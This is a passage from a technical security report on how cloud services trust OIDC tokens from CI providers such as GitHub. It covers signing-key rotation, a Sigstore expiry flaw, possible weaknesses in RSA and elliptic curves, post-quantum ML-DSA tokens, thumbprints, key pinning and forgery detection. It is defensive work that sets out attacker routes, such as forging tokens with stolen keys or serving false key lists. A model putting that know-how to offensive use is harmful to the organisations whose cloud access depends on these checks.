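GitHub took a more gradual approach when it replaced its commit-signing key in January 2024, after a flaw exposed credentials in one of its production containers. It began signing with a new key on 16 January, the day the old one expired, but kept showing newly uploaded commits with the old signature as verified until 23 January. That delay was reasonable because GitHub was highly confident that nobody had exploited the flaw. If there were evidence that an OIDC key had been stolen, the same delay would let a forger use every role that trusts GitHub for another week.

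#### A short token with lasting effects

Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a flaw that, until November 2026, let an attacker with one stolen ID token sign software through Sigstore indefinitely. Sigstore's tools accepted signatures made long after the token and its 10-minute certificate had expired.

Replacing GitHub's signing key would not have stopped this, because the attacker no longer needed a token from GitHub. The formula above would also have given the wrong answer, because it only works if credentials end when they are supposed to.

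Chainguard, a software security company, reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day. The details became public on 3 December. The example company's production servers check Sigstore signatures before they run an image, so the company needs to confirm that their checking software includes the fix.

### If the algorithm is weak

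Replacing a stolen key with another of the same type doesn't help if the algorithm is weak. An attacker with a practical way to derive a private key from the matching public key would only have to download the JWKS and do the calculation on their own computers.

Many issuers use 2,048-bit RSA keys. Allam and Arderne explain that Trigger.dev chose them because every major relying party accepts them. There is no public evidence that anyone can break such a key, but announcements in early December 2026 have made the choice of algorithm more pressing.

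#### What the agencies and AI companies announced

On 2 December, the National Security Agency, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

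Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the affected systems were not named and the discoveries were not described. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat, according to a report by The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a bug won't remove them. The companies didn't name an algorithm either. They plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner, to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They had previously expected the move to take several years.

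More detail may be slow to arrive. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already stopped the AI companies' cryptography research and wanted to see any future findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists security clearances among the rules under consideration.

#### What outsiders have inferred

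Some cryptographers have tried to identify the affected algorithm from the NSA's advice. The agency told operators of national security systems to look for several methods it doesn't approve, including most elliptic curves, a family of algorithms with much shorter keys than RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noted that the list left out RSA and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

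Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred a larger curve, P-384, and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the new advice could look the same with or without a new attack. This is a good reason not to read too much into the list.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, found further support for Valsorda's view in Google's plans for Chrome. The browser will stop trusting P-256, a common 256-bit curve, in the intermediate certificates used to sign websites' certificates, but will still accept 2,048-bit RSA there. Garrett thought P-256 was "probably bad" but couldn't tell how bad.

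There is even less evidence about RSA. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a private briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He then retreated to recommending the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

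In practice, the example company needs to know whether each issuer signs with RSA or P-256. AWS accepts both. The second column of the key list above shows `RSA` or `EC` (elliptic curve), so the company can see which issuers may need attention sooner. It should also ask which curves protect the web connection to the JWKS. An attacker who could forge a certificate for the issuer's address and redirect the relying party's connection could supply a false key list without breaking the token's RSA signature.

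#### Larger RSA keys and faster rotation

The NSA recommends 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as the baseline "for roots when updating infrastructure", and allows 2,048-bit RSA where older systems need it. Roots are the keys at the top of a certificate system, used to certify the keys below them. The advice is mainly for national security systems and their suppliers, and doesn't set a minimum for CI providers' token keys. The NSA describes these sizes as a stopgap before post-quantum algorithms.

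A CI provider could still adopt 3,072-bit RSA without waiting for a new standard. The token format stays the same, and the signature grows from 256 bytes to 384. The change would require the same five steps as any other rotation, and the provider should test it with the relying parties its customers use.

Regular rotation could also help against a slow attack. If working out a private key took three months and the issuer withdrew each key after one month, the attacker would always finish too late, because a forged signature is worthless once relying parties have dropped the key. Rotation doesn't protect recorded encrypted messages in this way, since an attacker who works out the key years later can still read them. Keeping the same signing keys for years, as GitLab found it had done, gives an attacker much more time. Rotating to another key of the same type wouldn't help if the attack took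 only hours.

### Post-quantum signatures for tokens

The long-term replacement for RSA signatures is ML-DSA, a post-quantum algorithm that NIST, the US standards agency, approved in 2024. It relies on mathematical structures called lattices. Anthropic published research on lattices at the end of November 2026, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the company had become "somewhat less confident" in ML-DSA's mathematics over the long run. Anthropic's method isn't a practical attack, and Anthropic and OpenAI describe the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated in a joint statement. NIST (2026) assessed the published research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

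A standard for using ML-DSA in tokens has existed since May 2026. Prorock and Steele (2026), in *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)*, specify it as RFC 9964, one of the numbered documents that set internet standards. It has three versions of increasing strength, and all have much larger signatures than RSA:

| Algorithm | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Signature in the token, characters |
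|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048 bits | About 260 | 256 | 342 |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | About 390 | 384 | 512 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,227 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 4,412 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 6,170 |

The figures in the last column are larger because tokens encode every three bytes as four characters. Even the smallest ML-DSA signature is more than nine times as long as a 2,048-bit RSA signature. Clients often send tokens in a web request header, which many web servers limit to about 8,000 characters by default. A token with an ML-DSA-87 signature and a long list of claims could exceed that limit.

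The standard also introduces a new key type, AKP, so relying parties have to update their software before they can read an ML-DSA key from a JWKS. AWS's set-up guide allows only RSA and elliptic-curve keys, which rules out ML-DSA until AWS changes that requirement. On 2 December, Amazon, Google and Microsoft supported the government's call for a faster transition, but that general commitment doesn't include a date for accepting ML-DSA tokens in their cloud login services. The company should ask each relying party for a date.

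Musings on Digital Identity's *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026) describes the new standard as the second of four steps: inventing the algorithms, standardising their use, updating software and deploying the updates. The early users it mentions make login hardware. One of them, Yubico, has built prototype security keys.

GitHub could start using ML-DSA before every relying party accepts it, because it knows which service each token is for and could keep signing with RSA where necessary. But customers would gain little protection while the RSA key remained in GitHub's JWKS. A forger who had broken that key could present an RSA token even to a relying party that normally received ML-DSA tokens. As Valsorda points out, systems that check identity are secure only once they no longer trust any vulnerable key. Each relying party would therefore have to refuse RSA tokens from GitHub,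 which could take slow-moving services years. US government agencies have until 2031 to move the digital signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum algorithms.

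## What thumbprints and pinned keys protect

When an administrator registers an issuer in AWS, the record includes a 40-character value called a thumbprint. AWS's *Obtain the thumbprint for an OpenID Connect identity provider* defines it as a hash of a certificate authority (CA) certificate. It's easy to confuse with a fingerprint of the issuer's signing key, which is a different value. A root CA usually delegates certifying websites to intermediate CAs, and the thumbprint identifies the top intermediate CA in the certificate chain for the issuer's web address.

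The record also contains the issuer's address and the audiences that AWS accepts, but it has no field for a signing key. AWS therefore accepts any suitable key in the JWKS, as long as the connection used to fetch it passes the certificate check. A token forged with a signing key stolen from GitHub also passes, because the matching public key is in GitHub's genuine JWKS.

The manual adds to the confusion by describing a second certificate "used to encrypt tokens", although CI providers sign their tokens rather than encrypt them.

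### The thumbprint of a signing key

A JWK thumbprint does identify a signing key. Jones and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Key (JWK) Thumbprint*, define it as a hash of the fields that make up the public key, written in alphabetical order without spaces. For an RSA key, the text to hash looks like this, with the long number shortened:

```json
{"e":"AQAB","kty":"RSA","n":"0vx7agoebGcQSuuP..."}
```

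Hashing the full version with SHA-256, a common hash function, gives `NzbLsXh8uDCcd-6MNwXF4W_7noWXFZAfHkxZsRGC9Xs`.

The JWK thumbprint calculation leaves out the key ID, which is only a label. An attacker who served a false JWKS could give their own key the same ID as GitHub's, but its thumbprint would be different. Some issuers use the thumbprint as the key ID, but relying parties don't have to recalculate it, so a familiar ID still doesn't prove that the key is the right one.

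JWK thumbprints work better for approving keys than for banning them. In Jones and Sakimura's example, an attacker multiplies the modulus of a banned RSA key by three. The altered key has a new thumbprint but still works about a third of the time.

### What a certificate thumbprint can stop

An attacker who can't steal GitHub's signing key might try to make AWS fetch a false JWKS. They would have to redirect AWS's connection to their own server and present a certificate for `token.actions.githubusercontent.com` that AWS accepts. If this worked, they could put their own public key in that JWKS and sign tokens with the matching private key.

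A certificate thumbprint limits which CA can have issued the certificate for the OIDC issuer's server. If an attacker tricked a different CA into issuing one, the thumbprint wouldn't match and AWS would refuse the connection. But AWS accepts any certificate the chosen CA has issued for the issuer's domain. CAs generally check that an applicant controls the domain, so someone who had hijacked it could probably get a certificate from the same CA. The thumbprint also doesn't help if an intruder adds a key to the JWKS on the issuer's real server.

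### How AWS came to rely less on thumbprints

In January 2022, the thumbprint check broke legitimate deployments that used OIDC. GitHub had renewed its web certificate, and the new one unexpectedly came from a different intermediate CA, so AWS rejected the connection. GitHub told customers to manually add a new thumbprint to the issuer's record in AWS.

A similar problem followed in June 2023, when GitHub's certificate had two possible intermediate certificates and its servers could return either one. Customers who had registered only one thumbprint saw errors, so GitHub advised them to register both. Neither failure involved GitHub's signing key.

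AWS then stopped using thumbprints for GitHub and began checking GitHub's certificate against its own library of trusted root CAs, as web browsers do. Customers didn't have to do anything. GitHub announced the change on 13 July in *OIDC integration with AWS no longer requires pinning of intermediate TLS certificates* (2023). *GitHub Actions と AWS を OIDC で連携するときに自動的に証明書の検証をしてくれるようになった* (kakakakakku, 2023), an engineer's blog post, quotes an AWS email that gives the start date as 6 July. AWS's set-up template still required a thumbprint, but the engineer found that a made-up one, the letter `a` repeated 40 times, worked.

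AWS re:Post's *oidc provider thumbprints optional*, an answer on AWS's help forum, lists the exceptions at that stage as Auth0, GitHub, Google and issuers that kept their JWKS in Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service. Other issuers were added later.

#### GitLab and Teleport

GitLab.com wasn't among the exceptions. In a public GitLab issue titled *All AWS OIDC integrations will break before 31th Dec 2024*, a user warned that connections to AWS would fail when the intermediate certificate behind `gitlab.com` expired, and again whenever GitLab's CA replaced that certificate. Customers couldn't update the thumbprint in advance, according to the user, who blamed AWS but suggested that GitLab could avoid the problem by moving its JWKS to S3.

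Teleport sells software that controls access to servers and cloud accounts. Its hosted service got its web certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that had changed its certificate chain. According to r0mant's *Teleport AWS integration now stores OIDC configuration in S3*, certificates signed after 8 February 2024 had a thumbprint that customers' AWS accounts didn't recognise. Teleport changed its set-up to store the public key and discovery document in a public S3 location.

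This solved the certificate problem, but those files now need protection too, because anyone who can overwrite them can add their own public key and sign tokens that AWS accepts. If the example company hosts an issuer's key list in S3, it should guard write access to that list as carefully as it guards the most powerful role that trusts the issuer.

#### When AWS still checks the thumbprint

In July 2024, before the date in the GitLab warning, AWS extended its use of trusted root CAs to issuers in general. According to the notice for its China regions (AWS, 2024), AWS now retrieves a thumbprint automatically and keeps it in the record, but ignores it if the issuer's certificate chains to a trusted root.

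The current manual lists the cases in which AWS still relies on the thumbprint:

- The issuer's certificate doesn't come from a CA that AWS trusts, or the issuer signed it itself.
- AWS can't retrieve the certificate.
- The issuer's server requires TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that secures web connections.

A made-up thumbprint would fail in all of these cases, so the company should replace any it finds with a real one. If the issuer's discovery document and JWKS are on different hosts, the fallback needs thumbprints for both. GitHub and GitLab.com each use one host for both files, but a company that runs its own issuer may use two.

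*GitHub* (2026), a tutorial on fabianlee.org, still uses Terraform to compute a thumbprint for GitHub despite the change. This is harmless as long as nobody mistakes the thumbprint for a check on GitHub's signing key.

The move to trusted roots made one attack slightly easier, since a fraudulent certificate from any CA in AWS's library could now work. It was still a sensible trade, because routine certificate changes had repeatedly stopped deployments or threatened to, and no attack that the thumbprint prevented appears in these accounts.

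### Fixing the signing keys themselves

Some relying parties let a customer pin keys by supplying a fixed list of public keys to use instead of the issuer's JWKS. Pinning protects against a false JWKS from any source, including an intruder on the issuer's own server, because the relying party never fetches the JWKS. It doesn't protect against a forger who has stolen the private key matching a pinned key, or against a token in which the issuer has signed false claims.

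The options differ between relying parties:

| Relying party | How to pin an outside issuer's keys | When the issuer starts using a new key |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Upload a JWKS file with up to eight keys | Refuses new tokens until the customer uploads the new key |
| HashiCorp Vault | List the keys under `jwt_validation_pubkeys` | Refuses new tokens until the customer edits the list |
| Teleport | Put a JWKS in the `static_jwks` setting | Refuses new tokens until the customer edits the setting |
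| Kubernetes | No direct setting known | Fetches the new key |
| AWS | No setting | Fetches the new key |
| Azure | No setting known | Fetches the new key |

Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with other identity providers* describes uploading keys as a way to use an issuer that can't be reached from the internet. Each upload replaces all the previous keys, and the customer can't restore them, so it should keep its own copy of every file. Uploading an empty file deletes the pinned keys and makes Google Cloud fetch keys from the issuer again. An automated update therefore needs to check that its file isn't empty before uploading it, because a failed download could otherwise remove the protection.

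In Vault, each login method, or backend, can get its keys in only one way, according to HashiCorp's *JWT/OIDC auth method*, so a backend with fixed keys can't fall back on the issuer's JWKS. A backend that fetches the JWKS can be set to accept only certificates from a CA that the customer has chosen. That setting protects the connection, much as AWS's thumbprint does, but still lets the issuer change its signing keys.

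Teleport's *github actions* describes a fixed-key option for GitHub's tokens. Teleport's *Deploying tbot with any OIDC provider via Generic OIDC* describes another for tokens from any OIDC issuer, which doesn't require Teleport to reach the issuer's discovery document or JWKS.

Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers, can accept tokens from outside issuers too. The example settings in Kubernetes' *structured authentication moves to beta* (2024) include the issuer's audiences and a CA certificate for the connection, but no signing keys. Another setting, `discoveryURL`, could point to copies of the discovery document and JWKS on the company's own server. The company would then control the key list, but would have to update it and keep that server secure.

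#### When pinning is practical

When PyPI's developers designed trusted publishing, they considered hard-coding GitHub's keys. woodruffw (2022), in *Limetime management for OIDC JWKS*, pointed out that someone would have to edit the code whenever an issuer changed its keys, and that PyPI would probably reject genuine tokens in the meantime. The developers chose instead to fetch the issuer's list of keys again whenever a token had an unfamiliar key ID.

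Issuers often expect applications to fetch their current keys. Login.gov, the US government's login service, replaces its key at least once a year and, in *Certificates*, tells applications to read its current list of keys. Okta replaces keys about four times a year and publishes the new ones a few weeks ahead, but it has no built-in way to notify customers of the change.

Pinning suits an issuer that the company runs, because the same staff can update the relying party before they change the key. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with Kubernetes* describes this arrangement for a self-hosted cluster, which issues tokens to the software it runs. The administrator downloads the cluster's JWKS and uploads it to Google Cloud. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-1393*, the cluster builds the JWKS from key files on its own servers, so an administrator can prepare the next upload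 in advance.

A company that relies on a shared issuer doesn't choose when the issuer's keys change. OpenPubkey, a project that links public keys to OIDC identities, estimates that GitHub changes its keys about every 84 days and Google about every 14. A relying party that pinned GitHub's keys would need to update them about four times a year. A pin on GitLab.com's keys, which GitLab staff described as never rotated, could have worked for years and then failed at the first rotation, perhaps long after everyone had forgotten about it.

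#### A rotation without notice

Suppose the example company keeps a backup of its weights in Google Cloud and has uploaded GitHub's only current key, A. At 09:00 on a Monday, GitHub starts signing with a new key, B, without telling customers.

At 09:10 the backup job presents a token signed with key B. Google Cloud refuses it because B isn't among the uploaded keys. The company's AWS deployments may still work, because AWS fetches GitHub's key list, so an engineer could easily blame Google Cloud. The quickest check is to compare the key ID in the token's header with the IDs in the uploaded file.

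To restore the backups without giving up the protection, an engineer should check GitHub's JWKS before uploading it. If an attacker has tampered with the list, uploading it approves the attacker's key. The engineer should download the list over more than one network, compare the JWK thumbprints, and look for confirmation from GitHub. If this takes until 10:30, the backups will have been down for 80 minutes. The new file should leave out key A if GitHub has stopped using it and the last tokens signed with it have expired.

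An emergency rotation would be worse. Suppose GitHub discovers on Saturday at noon that someone has stolen A, and immediately replaces it with B. AWS drops A when it next renews its copy of the list. Google Cloud still has A pinned, and if no backup runs over the weekend, there is no failed job to alert the staff. The thief can use the backup role until the engineer uploads the new file at 10:30 on Monday, 46.5 hours later. Any cloud credentials the thief already holds will keep working after the upload.

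Keeping old keys to avoid outages has the same weakness. If the company added each new GitHub key without removing any, it would reach Google Cloud's limit of eight keys in about 19 months. By then the first key would have been out of use for more than 16 months, but a stolen copy of it would still work.

The company is therefore better off letting its relying parties fetch GitHub's keys, unless it has staff ready to update a pin at any hour. Even with that staff, it can't pin the keys for its 120 AWS roles.

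### Watching for unexpected keys

A company can also let its relying parties fetch keys as usual, and raise an alarm when the list changes. The commands below read a JWKS file saved on the same day and print the JWK thumbprint of each RSA or elliptic-curve key:

```sh
jq -cS '.keys[]
  | if .kty == "RSA" then {e, kty, n}
    elif .kty == "EC" then {crv, kty, x, y}
    else error("Unexpected key type") end' "jwks-$(date +%F).json" |
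while IFS= read -r key; do
  printf '%s' "$key" | openssl dgst -sha256 -binary |
    base64 | tr '+/' '-_' | tr -d '='
done
```

The company keeps a list of the thumbprints it has reviewed, and a new one triggers the alarm. Comparing only key IDs would miss a false key that reuses a known ID. The alarm should also go off when a key disappears, because an unexpected removal may be the first sign of an emergency at the issuer.

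An alarm doesn't break deployments, and GitHub changes its keys rarely enough that there would be only a few alarms a year. It can also cover all the company's issuers, including those whose keys AWS won't let the company pin. But it can't stop relying parties from accepting the new key before anyone has looked at it.

The alarm has blind spots too:

- **Theft of a current key.** The forger uses a key that is already in the list, so the list doesn't change.
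- **False claims from the issuer.** The issuer signs these with its usual key.
- **A false list sent only to the relying party.** If an attacker redirects AWS's connection but not the company's, the company still sees the genuine JWKS. Checking from several networks, including a server in AWS, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.
- **A brief change between checks.** A daily check would probably miss a false list that appeared for five minutes, yet a relying party that fetched it might keep the false key for hours.

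Checks every few minutes reduce the last problem. According to GitLab's *JWKS keys fetch for token-based Authentication*, the servers behind GitLab's own AI features keep their copies of keys for 24 hours, so a key can remain in use that long. The page describes log messages for failed downloads and incomplete lists, but no alarm for a key that shouldn't be there. A company that already watches for failed downloads could add one with little extra work.

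Someone still has to decide whether a new key is genuine. Sigstore's developers ran into this problem in *OIDC public key transparency log*, a discussion about a public log of issuers' keys. One pointed out that only the issuer can confirm this with certainty. Another thought the log would still be useful for investigating incidents and checking old keys against newly discovered weaknesses.

*Reducing Trust in Automated Certificate Authorities via Proofs-of-Authentication* (2023) proposes a more detailed design. A CA such as Sigstore's would log every change it sees in an issuer's JWKS, and independent witnesses would compare each entry with the issuer's current key list. Anyone could later check which keys the issuer was publishing at a given time. This would make a false key list sent to one victim easier to recognise, but a forger with a stolen key would still leave no trace in the log.

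The Sigstore discussion also raised the stronger idea of logging the tokens themselves in a form that protects privacy, and refusing any token without proof that it is in the log. A forger would then have to record every forged token where the issuer could find it. Issuers would have to cooperate, and relying parties such as AWS would have to check the proof.

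## Limiting the damage and responding when an issuer fails

An extra check stops a forged token only if it depends on something the issuer doesn't control. Someone with GitHub's signing key can forge any claim in its tokens, so a trust policy that checks `runner_environment`, the claim that records whose machine ran the job, doesn't stop them. Sigstore signatures and approval steps in GitHub environments have the same weakness because they also depend on GitHub.

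### Checks outside the token

#### Network origin

AWS gets a request's source network address from the connection itself, so GitHub can't supply a false one. The example company can use this address to refuse requests to read weights from outside its own network. It should put this address condition on the weight storage as well as on the three roles' trust policies, because a trust policy governs only the token exchange. Without the condition on the storage, someone who copied credentials out of a running job could use them to read the weights from anywhere.

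This works poorly with GitHub's own runners because many customers share the runners' network addresses. A rule that admits those addresses also admits a forger who opens a GitHub account and runs a job on one of those runners. The company would have to move the jobs that use the weight roles to self-hosted runners, which are machines it operates inside its network.

The network condition stops someone who has only the signing key. But self-hosted runners still receive their jobs from GitHub, so an intruder who controls GitHub's job system could send a job to a runner inside the network.

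#### Another party's signature, or a person's approval

AWS's token exchange accepts only one token, so something else has to check a second signature. The example company's production servers, which already require a Sigstore signature in the name of a GitHub workflow, could also require one from a release service that the company runs with its own key.

The release service needs evidence of code review that doesn't depend on GitHub, so checking GitHub's own review records isn't enough. Reviewers could provide that evidence by signing the exact version of the code with hardware keys that they hold.

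A person can also approve each use of a weight role, provided the company records the approval outside GitHub. AWS has a similar feature for suppliers of products that customers use with AWS. The customer approves a supplier's temporary access in AWS and can end it there immediately, according to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*. The feature doesn't cover CI jobs, but the company could build its own version, where an engineer logs in through the company's login service and approves the deployment. The deployment role must not be able to write the approval record. The company's own tools should also calculate a hash of the files and show it to the approver, because a job controlled by an attacker could describe the files falsely.

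#### Organisation-wide denials

An AWS resource control policy (RCP) sets an upper limit on what anyone can do with the resources in a group of accounts. A denial at the top of the organisation applies to every account below it, as AWS's *RCP evaluation* explains.

AWS's *resource control policy examples* include one that denies GitHub tokens whose subject doesn't begin with the customer's own organisation. One such policy would cover nearly all the example company's roles, including any where someone forgot the subject condition. It stops other GitHub customers but not someone who can forge tokens, because a forger can set the subject claim to match.

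The sample has room for only one subject pattern. If the company filled in `repo:example-ai/*`, the policy would also block its own repositories created after 15 July 2026, because their subjects have an `@` after the organisation's name. To allow them, the policy needs a second pattern, `repo:example-ai@123456/*`.

Denials that don't depend on the token give more protection against forgery. For example, an RCP can block all reads of weight storage from outside the company's network. However, the security vendor Native points out that RCPs don't apply to an organisation's management account, so none of the 120 roles should be there. AWS also warns that a denial can block legitimate work, and tells customers to test each policy carefully.

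#### Short sessions and fewer exposed roles

Short sessions don't depend on the claims either. After the issuer withdraws a key, a forger can keep access for the cache lifetime plus the credential lifetime. Short sessions reduce the credential lifetime, but they don't prevent the first theft.

Preventing GitHub tokens from assuming the roles that can read the weights would limit the damage more. The `model-deploy` job now reads the weights directly. The company could instead run a deployment service inside AWS, using a role that AWS assigns to the machine and that doesn't trust GitHub. The GitHub job would only name a version, and the service would copy that version to a fixed list of servers. A forger could then trigger an unwanted deployment but couldn't read the weights this way.

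The company would also have to stop GitHub jobs, including those that use the 15 production roles, from changing the deployment service or the servers that load the weights. Updates to the service and servers would become slower because someone would have to release them another way.

### When two issuers are worse than one

Adding a second issuer can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether an attacker needs to defeat only one issuer or both. Suppose the chance that attackers can obtain false tokens in a given year is 1% for GitHub and 3% for the second issuer. These figures are invented because too few cases are known to estimate real ones.

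If either failure is enough, the company stays safe only in a year when neither issuer fails:

**1 − (0.99 × 0.97) = 0.0397, or 3.97%**

If an attacker needs both to fail, and the failures are independent, the chance is:

**0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, or 0.03%**

| Arrangement | What an attacker needs | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| A role trusts only GitHub | A false GitHub token | 1% |
| A role accepts a token from GitHub or from the second issuer | Either false token | 3.97% |
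| The second issuer accepts GitHub's token and gives the job a new one for AWS | Either false token | 3.97% |
| The job needs separate access through each issuer | Both false tokens | 0.03% |

A company could easily end up with the arrangement in the second row by accident, for example by adding GitLab to its trust policies so that it can deploy when GitHub is down. The third row describes a broker that checks GitHub's token. A forged token passes that check, and an attacker who steals the broker's own key doesn't need GitHub. Both arrangements almost quadruple the risk in this example.

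The last row takes more work on AWS. One way is to encrypt the weight files before uploading them. A role that trusts GitHub can download the encrypted files, and a different role, which trusts only the second issuer, can use the decryption key. Someone who forged tokens with GitHub's signing key could then download the files but not decrypt them. The company has to encrypt the files itself because AWS's usual storage encryption returns a readable file to any role that has permission to download it and use the key, and a normal deployment role would have both permissions.

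#### Causes that two issuers share

The 0.03% figure assumes that the two issuers fail independently. If half of GitHub's failures also affected the second issuer, the chance of both failing in the same year would be GitHub's 1% chance of failure × 50% = 0.5%, nearly 17 times as high.

Two issuers with different names can share many weaknesses. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and GitHub (2026) reported that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, handled up to 64.3% of reads from GitHub's main application in August. A second issuer on Azure might therefore share some of GitHub's weaknesses. If GitHub jobs deploy the second issuer's software, someone who can forge GitHub's tokens could use those jobs' roles to change that software. One administrator's laptop might have access to both issuers, or both might sign with an algorithm that someone learns to break.

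Requiring both issuers also means that an outage at either one stops the job. If GitHub were unavailable 1% of the time and the second issuer 3%, and their outages were independent, the job would be blocked 3.97% of the time. The company may accept that much downtime for the weights but not for all 120 roles.

### OpenPubkey's cosigner

OpenPubkey is a published design that can require both parties. Its basic form doesn't, as Heilman (2023), in *How to Use OpenPubkey with GitHub Actions Workloads*, shows with a GitHub job:

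1. The job creates a new pair of keys.
2. It asks GitHub for an ID token, with a hash of its public key and some random data as the audience.
3. GitHub signs the token, including that hash.
4. The job adds its public key, the random data and its own signature. OpenPubkey calls the result a PK token.
5. A verifier checks GitHub's signature with GitHub's public key, then uses the job's public key to check anything the job has signed.

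This removes the need for the certificate authority that Sigstore uses, but the verifier still relies on GitHub. Someone with GitHub's signing key could create a PK token in the name of any job.

OpenPubkey adds a second signer, the MFA cosigner, for people who log in. This separate service checks the person through multi-factor authentication, such as a hardware key, and then also signs the PK token. Heilman gives the example of a thief who has Google's signing key and wants to impersonate a user called Alice. If the verifier requires both signatures, the thief can't do this with Google's key alone.

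OpenPubkey doesn't support the cosigner for automated jobs, which is a serious limit for a company that mainly needs to protect those jobs. Adding support wouldn't be easy, because a job has only the credentials that GitHub gave it, whereas a person can present a hardware key to the cosigner. The cosigner would need evidence from another source, such as the company's own runners.

*DiVerify* (2024) has a similar problem. It proposes that Sigstore's certificate authority issue a certificate only if a set number of identity providers confirm the signer, and it describes a working prototype. The paper assumes that attackers can't compromise that many providers, because providers have different defences and past attacks usually hit one at a time. That is plausible for unrelated companies, but the design works by confirming that a person controls the same account, such as an email address, at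 several providers. A GitHub job exists only at GitHub, so other providers such as Google can't confirm it.

In December 2023, Docker planned to use OpenPubkey in GitHub jobs to sign statements about its official container images. OpenPubkey also has a tool, OPKSSH, for logging in to servers over SSH. Cloudflare acquired OPKSSH with the company BastionZero and then gave it to the OpenPubkey project, according to Cloudflare's *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)*.

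*OIDC²* (2023), which proposes a rival design, argues that OpenPubkey suits only a small set of approved services because its users have to know which client programs to trust. This matters less to a company that controls both the client programs and the services that accept their tokens. The bigger obstacle for the example company is that AWS accepts ordinary ID tokens but not PK tokens, which carry a second signature, so OpenPubkey can't directly protect the company's 120 roles.

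### Matching exchanges to jobs

A forged token doesn't correspond to any real CI job, so the company can look for forgeries by comparing every token exchange in AWS's logs with the jobs that GitHub recorded.

| Field in AWS's log | What to compare it with | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The job's repository and branch or environment | No such job ran |
| Time of the exchange | The job's start and finish | Someone used a token outside the job |
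| Source address | The company's own runners, if the job uses them | The request came from another machine |
| Session name | The run's ID, if the workflow puts it there | The caller invented or reused an ID |

The example log entry that AWS publishes contains neither the ID of the CI run nor an ID for the token. The caller chooses the session name, so the company can fill this gap by setting every workflow to use GitHub's run ID as the name. A forger who knows a real run's ID could copy it, but the forged session would have to match that run's repository and time, and it would create an extra exchange for the run. The company should therefore check the number of exchanges per run as well as the ID.

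The log entry also contains the access key ID of the temporary credentials. Later entries show the role but not the token's subject, so this key ID is what connects an exchange to the actions that followed it. In CloudTrail Lake, the query looks like this:

```sql
SELECT eventTime, eventSource, eventName, sourceIPAddress
FROM <event-data-store-id>
WHERE userIdentity.accessKeyId = '<access key ID from the exchange>'
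ORDER BY eventTime
```

Reads of individual weight files appear only if the company has turned on logging for them.

#### Delay and false alarms

The company can't check a log entry until AWS delivers it, and then the check has to run. Elastic's *AWS AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity from Kubernetes SA and External ASN*, a ready-made detection rule for Kubernetes tokens, runs every five minutes and looks back over the last six. A similar schedule for GitHub tokens would add at most five minutes to AWS's delivery time, which the company can measure with a test exchange. A forger could finish copying the weights before the alarm, so matching is better at revealing a theft and showing its extent than at preventing one.

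The rule should also allow for ordinary behaviour:

- A job may exchange several tokens because a step failed and ran again, or because its credentials expired.
- A search by branch finds no job if the subject names an environment instead.
- Legitimate requests may pass through a proxy or VPN. Elastic lists both as likely causes of false alarms for its own rule.
- The matching tool may be unable to read GitHub's records.

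The last problem could easily have occurred on 12 March 2026. For about three and a half hours, some GitHub Apps couldn't obtain tokens to act on GitHub, according to GitHub's *Actions failures to download (401 Unauthorized)* (2026). GitHub wrongly rejected about 1.3% of requests. If the company's matching tool used a GitHub App, it might have failed to find real jobs. The tool should report "could not check" separately from "no matching job", and retry the failed checks later.

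A lack of failed attempts in the log is weak evidence too. AWS may not record requests that are too malformed to pass as legitimate, so a forger's early mistakes may leave no entry.

#### When GitHub's own records are false

Matching compares the claims in a GitHub token with GitHub's record of the job, so it does not detect an intruder who can create false jobs as well as tokens. It also does not detect someone who takes over an employee's GitHub account and runs a real job, or a new owner who uses an abandoned name.

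In these cases, it would help to have a third record, such as logs from the company's own runners or the approvals it keeps in AWS. GitHub can also stream its audit log to the company's AWS storage. If no one can change that copy, the two logs will differ when an intruder later deletes records at GitHub, although a record that was false from the start would still look normal.

The inventory should list audit log streaming separately, because AWS's sample policies give it a different shared issuer address, `oidc-configuration.audit-log.githubusercontent.com`. The company should compare that address's public keys with those of GitHub's main issuer. If they share a key, someone who can forge the main issuer's tokens could also write to the audit storage.

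### A runbook for a suspected forgery

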